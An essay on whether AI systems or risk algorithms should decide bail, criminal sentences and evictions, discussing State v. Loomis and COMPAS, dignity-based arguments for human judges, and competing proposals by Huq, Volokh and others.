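Courts could test whether an AI judge takes a litigant's statement into account by running each case again without it. If the result never changed in thousands of cases, the hearings would be a formality. If it changed only rarely, courts would need to examine the cases before concluding the same, because some statements should make no difference. Courts can't test a human judge this way, because the judge can't forget the statement and decide the case afresh.

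## Criminal sentencing and the dignity argument for a human judge

Software was influencing real prison sentences well before researchers gave language models mock appeals to decide. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge read a report with risk scores from COMPAS, a program whose formula was kept secret by its developer, Northpointe. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision. His appeal reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 as *State v. Loomis*.

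### A secret formula in a Wisconsin courtroom

COMPAS used Loomis's criminal file and an interview to rate him from 1 to 10 on three risks: offending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. It rated him high risk on all three. Justice Bradley (2016) explained in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* that such scores show how people with similar records tend to behave, not how likely a particular person is to reoffend. A young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never been violent.

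The report included a warning that the scores should not be used to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. Loomis objected on three grounds.

| Loomis's objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He could not test the scores' accuracy, because the formula was secret | He could check the 21 answers about his record in the COMPAS report, and argue that the scores were wrong |
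| The scores judged him by group data, not as an individual | A judge may weigh group data alongside facts about the defendant |
| The scores took his sex into account | Men and women reoffend at different rates, so ignoring sex would make the scores less accurate |

Checking the answers was of limited use to Loomis, because he could confirm that COMPAS had his twelve arrests right but could not find out how much they had raised his scores. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS. If that holds in Wisconsin, the state could have used a simple published formula without losing accuracy. Abrahamson also complained that her colleagues had refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief, then repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

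The court rejected the appeal but set conditions on using the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies raise questions about racial bias, that nobody has yet validated the scores for Wisconsin, and that Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing.

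These conditions are hard to apply. For Loomis the alternative to probation was prison, so a score that helped show he was unsafe to supervise also helped send him there. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider the scores but not rely on them. It is unclear how anyone, including the judge, could tell the difference. The trial judge later said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the scores, and the court accepted this, though nobody could test whether it was true.

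*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about defendants, and some also received an estimate of the risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the probability of jail for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for relatively poor defendants from 45.8% to 61.2%. A judge could contribute to this pattern without noticing it in any single case.

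*Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process, meaning a fair legal procedure. The criticism seems right about the written warnings, which call for care but include no way to check whether judges are careful. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, complains more broadly that governments around the world have come to depend on this kind of safeguard.

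### Why a correct sentence might still wrong someone

Better software could answer most of Loomis's complaints. It could publish its formula, read his whole file and work equally well for rich and poor defendants. The philosopher Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that letting it sentence him would still be wrong, even if human experts agreed with the sentence. The argument has five steps:

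1. A judge has a particular relationship with a defendant, and owes that person justice and respect.
2. When a decision affects a fundamental interest such as life or liberty, respect takes more than a right answer. Somebody must endorse the decision for this defendant, aware of what it will do to the defendant's life. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight".
3. Only a moral agent can do that. An AI system can pursue goals, but it has no self-consciousness, does not share human vulnerability and cannot take responsibility.
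4. An official who merely reports the system's output has not endorsed the decision either.
5. So a machine's sentence wrongs the defendant even when it is correct.

The idea of respect in this argument comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who distinguished two kinds in 1977. Appraisal respect is esteem that people earn, as a good musician does. Recognition respect means taking seriously the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to treat them, and everyone can claim it. The distinction suits a criminal court because a burglar may have earned no esteem and still have a full claim to recognition respect.

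Susienka adds that recognition has to come from someone who makes the decision. One could object that legislators who design a careful and merciful sentencing system have already taken defendants seriously as persons. The reply would be that none of those legislators has considered the individual defendant being sentenced. Much of the disagreement about machine judges is about whether respect can be built into a system in advance or has to be shown to each person individually.

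Susienka also defends the third step against possible progress in AI, adding that even if a machine could bear moral weight, people would still have to ask whether they should pass on to it the obligations they have to one another. The complaint that AI judges people by statistics about others like them is a weaker part of the case, and the main argument does not depend on it. It is a fair criticism of COMPAS but a less fair one of a language model that reads everything in the file, and human judges also draw on their memories of similar defendants.

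Small disputes can still be delegated because they place little moral burden on anyone. An adjudicator who makes the wrong decision about a £300 deposit has not changed the course of someone's life. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in "at least some" high-stakes cases, probably those about liberty, health and relationships. She wants public debate to settle which cases qualify. She would also allow concessions, for example to people who prefer a machine because their country's courts have a history of bias.

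The tenant also has a claim to recognition respect, so the argument for this limit must assume that respect requires more personal attention when the stakes are higher. That is plausible, since few people would want a judge to agonise over a parking ticket, but it makes the limit a matter of degree.

### The people who hand over the decision

Susienka thinks that delegation also damages the people who delegate. Suppose the law requires ten years in prison for a 19-year-old who lent a friend a car for a robbery. A judge who has to tell him his sentence may come to think the law is unjust and say so in the judgment. Software that only applies the law would not assess whether it is just. To argue that citizens in general are harmed too, Susienka draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy needs everyone to help form the values they live by and starts to fail when people lose their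 sense of "effective responsibility". People who leave punishment to machines may stop seeing it as something they do to one another.

This part of the argument is largely a prediction, and it is open to doubt. Most citizens have no part in sentencing now, and a judge who has passed a thousand similar sentences may have stopped asking whether they are just. The argument still complicates consent, because a defendant who gives up a personal claim to a human judge cannot release everyone else from responsibility for how their courts punish.

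In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons (2026) discuss a different kind of dignity, that of the judge's office. In their view, technology cannot reduce the dignity all people have as human beings, although people can fail to respect it. The dignity of an office can rise and fall, because it depends on how judges behave and how the public treats them. If a stranger spits near an appeal judge on her way to lunch without knowing who she is, he insults her but not her office.

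Tamez and Symons argue that judges earn much of their standing by giving reasons. A judge who adopts a recommendation from an opaque system cannot fully explain it, while one who rejects it may look irrational. They compare AI to a law clerk who finds material and drafts memos, but doubt that it can replace a respected colleague, who can press a judge to think again.

They also consider whether fewer prisoners and fairer outcomes would justify some loss of judicial dignity. Their main reply is that algorithms have not yet shown large enough benefits. That reply depends on outcomes, so better evidence could overturn it. It would be hard to justify keeping people in jail to protect the standing of judges. The dignity of the office matters more for how it serves defendants, who need someone able to explain the sentence and answer for it.

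### What human judges may cost defendants

The best-known evidence of those benefits concerns bail, where a judge decides whether to jail a defendant before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released, then simulated letting it decide. The algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

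Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers dealt with this problem partly by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Because of the near-random assignment, the two sets of defendants should be much alike. The algorithm can then select the ten it rates riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to be jailed as well. That leaves 80 people whose behaviour after release is on record, and researchers can compare them with the strict judge's 80. If the algorithm's 80 committed fewer crimes, it chose better than the strict judge.

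These figures are upper estimates from a simulation, and courts would lose some of the gain if judges could overrule the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Lack of feedback may be one reason, since judges seldom find out straight away whether they were right. In the experiments reported in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020), people predicted reoffending about as well as algorithms on one set of cases but worse on three others, and the gap was especially large without immediate feedback.

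None of this shows that a machine would be better at sentencing. Bail depends mainly on a prediction, but a sentence is also supposed to punish, deter and rehabilitate, and a court that knows a man has a 40% chance of reoffending still does not know how much punishment his crime deserves. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that automated decisions often rely so heavily on what can be counted that the nature of the decision changes. Sentencing by risk alone would be such a change, because the court would no longer be deciding what punishment the crime deserves.

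Bail is still a problem for Susienka, because jail before trial is a loss of liberty and her argument seems to require a human decision there too. A compromise would let the algorithm release defendants but allow only a judge to jail them. Few defendants would object to being released by an algorithm. The compromise would capture only part of the 41.9%, because some of the algorithm's gain comes from jailing risky defendants whom judges release. It might also trouble victims, to whom Susienka thinks judges have duties as well.

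### A good machine instead of a human

The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that there is any general right of this kind. Huq considers four possible grounds for it: overall accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the need for individual and reasoned decisions, and wider effects on social power. He finds that none of them justifies a general right, and prefers a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision that also protects due process, privacy and equality. (Susienka cites Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads him more accurately, as wanting better decisions from either humans or machines.)

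A risk tool is well calibrated in the statistical sense if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk go on to reoffend. Calibration is not enough by itself, since a tool that gave everyone the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A calibrated tool can also have different error rates for two groups, even if, in both groups, 60% of the people it labels high-risk and 20% of those it labels low-risk reoffend.

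| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk, out of 100 | 50 | 20 |
| People who do not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of those, wrongly labelled high-risk | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, but someone in group A who would never reoffend is three times as likely to get the worse label. ProPublica reported a similar pattern among about 10,000 defendants in Florida, where COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants than white defendants as high-risk. Northpointe disputes the analysis. Huq's right includes equality, but a court applying the right would have to decide which kind of equality it protects.

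Huq would check the tool as a whole and put less trust in individual appeals. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines mostly wealthy parents appealing their children's low grades. If the grades were right and flawed human reviewers raised them, appeals would add errors. Checking the whole tool is the better way to find a fault that affects thousands of people, but it does little for a defendant in jail who needs someone to look at his case soon.

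Huq, like Susienka, would keep machines away from decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". They differ over the predictive parts of bail and sentencing, which Huq thinks machines could handle. Both could accept a machine for the prediction and a person for the judgement about what someone deserves if a court can keep the two separate, but *Loomis* shows how easily they get mixed.

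Eugene Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) goes further and would let AI judge cases if its opinions were persuasive enough. Volokh proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts grades them without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It could start by drafting opinions for human judges, then decide cases itself if they consistently adopted its drafts. Its ability to find facts would need a separate test.

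One weakness of the test is that a persuasive opinion can be wrong. Vos has described machines giving equally compelling reasons for opposite outcomes, and judges may adopt drafts because they are busy. The test also hides the author, which is fair if only the text matters, but Susienka thinks it matters whether anyone stands behind the text. Volokh answers that people should judge the output, not the method, as they would with a machine that diagnosed illness reliably. But a patient mainly wants to get well, whereas a criminal sentence is partly a message from the community to the offender, and such a message may need someone to stand behind it.

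A machine judge could also show some kinds of respect that a human cannot. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a country where a model called Judge.AI decides cases and gives advisory opinions beforehand, so somebody unsure whether a business plan was legal could ask the judge before going ahead. Offering this advice treats people as capable of planning their lives around the law, which is a process reason to favour machines. This reason is weaker in most criminal sentencing, because people rarely need advice to know that acts such as robbery are illegal.

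### Whether a hurried judge shows respect

A judge who hears 60 bail cases in a six-hour day has six minutes for each. If that judge reads the charge, glances at the defendant and names a sum, probably no one has borne the moral weight of the decision. By Susienka's standard, the defendant has then been denied something important, even though a human decided.

A human judge needs discretion as well as time. The US federal sentencing guidelines of the 1980s originally bound judges, and Tamez and Symons report that judges still rely heavily on them now that they are advisory. A judge who must impose whatever a table prescribes is much like an official reading out a machine's answer. So the dignity argument, if it works, supports a right to a judge with enough time and discretion to consider the person, which costs far more to provide than a right to have a human sign the sentence.

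One could reply that even a hurried judge can stop and listen when a defendant says that nobody is at home with his children. Software could react to the same words, but in Susienka's view it could not recognise him as a fellow human being. This difference is real, but it matters little to the next 59 defendants if the judge almost never stops to listen.

The dignity argument is hardest to defend to someone who would have stayed out of jail if a machine had decided. Suppose that judges wrongly jail 50 of every 1,000 defendants and a machine would wrongly jail 30. Keeping the judges means wrongly jailing 20 more people so that all 1,000 can have a human decision. Any of those 20 could reasonably say that a night in a cell harmed their dignity more than a decision by software would have.

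Courts sometimes give up accuracy for the sake of respect, as when they exclude a true confession because the police obtained it by torture. But that rule protects defendants and places the burden on the public, whereas defendants themselves lose liberty if courts protect their dignity by insisting on a less accurate human judge. When a machine is clearly more accurate, it therefore seems wrong to impose a human judge on a defendant who understands the difference and wants the machine. The choice would have to be free, which it would not be if asking for a judge meant another month in jail.

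### An eviction over £450

Small disputes are hardest to separate from serious ones when a dispute over a small sum can have large consequences. Suppose a tenant loses some shifts at work and falls £450 behind with her rent, and her landlord asks a court to evict her. The sum is about as small as in the dispute over a deposit, but if she loses, her family loses its home and her children may have to change schools. If a later ruling goes in her favour, someone else may already have moved in.

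The expected-cost test already gives a different result in this case if the court counts the harm rather than the debt. On the invented figures used earlier, if only one in eight of the people wronged appeals, a human is cheaper than a machine once an error costs more than about £7,700. A wrongful eviction could easily cost a family that much, and a tenant would find it hard to appeal while packing and looking for somewhere to sleep.

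Susienka's argument leads to a similar answer for a different reason. Eviction is less severe than prison, but it can damage the tenant's health and relationships, which are among the interests Susienka would protect. A person who understands what eviction would mean for this family should decide whether to evict them.

Software could still do part of the work by adding up the payments and dismissing the landlord's claim if the rent had been paid, since the tenant would stay at home and the landlord could appeal. Even the sums need care. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

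The harder question is whether the tenant should lose her home for missing two payments after six years of paying on time, or get another month to catch up. A human judge can weigh that only if the law allows it. If the law requires eviction as soon as the debt passes a fixed sum, the judge can do little more than check the arithmetic, and the tenant would gain more from a change in the law than from a human hearing.
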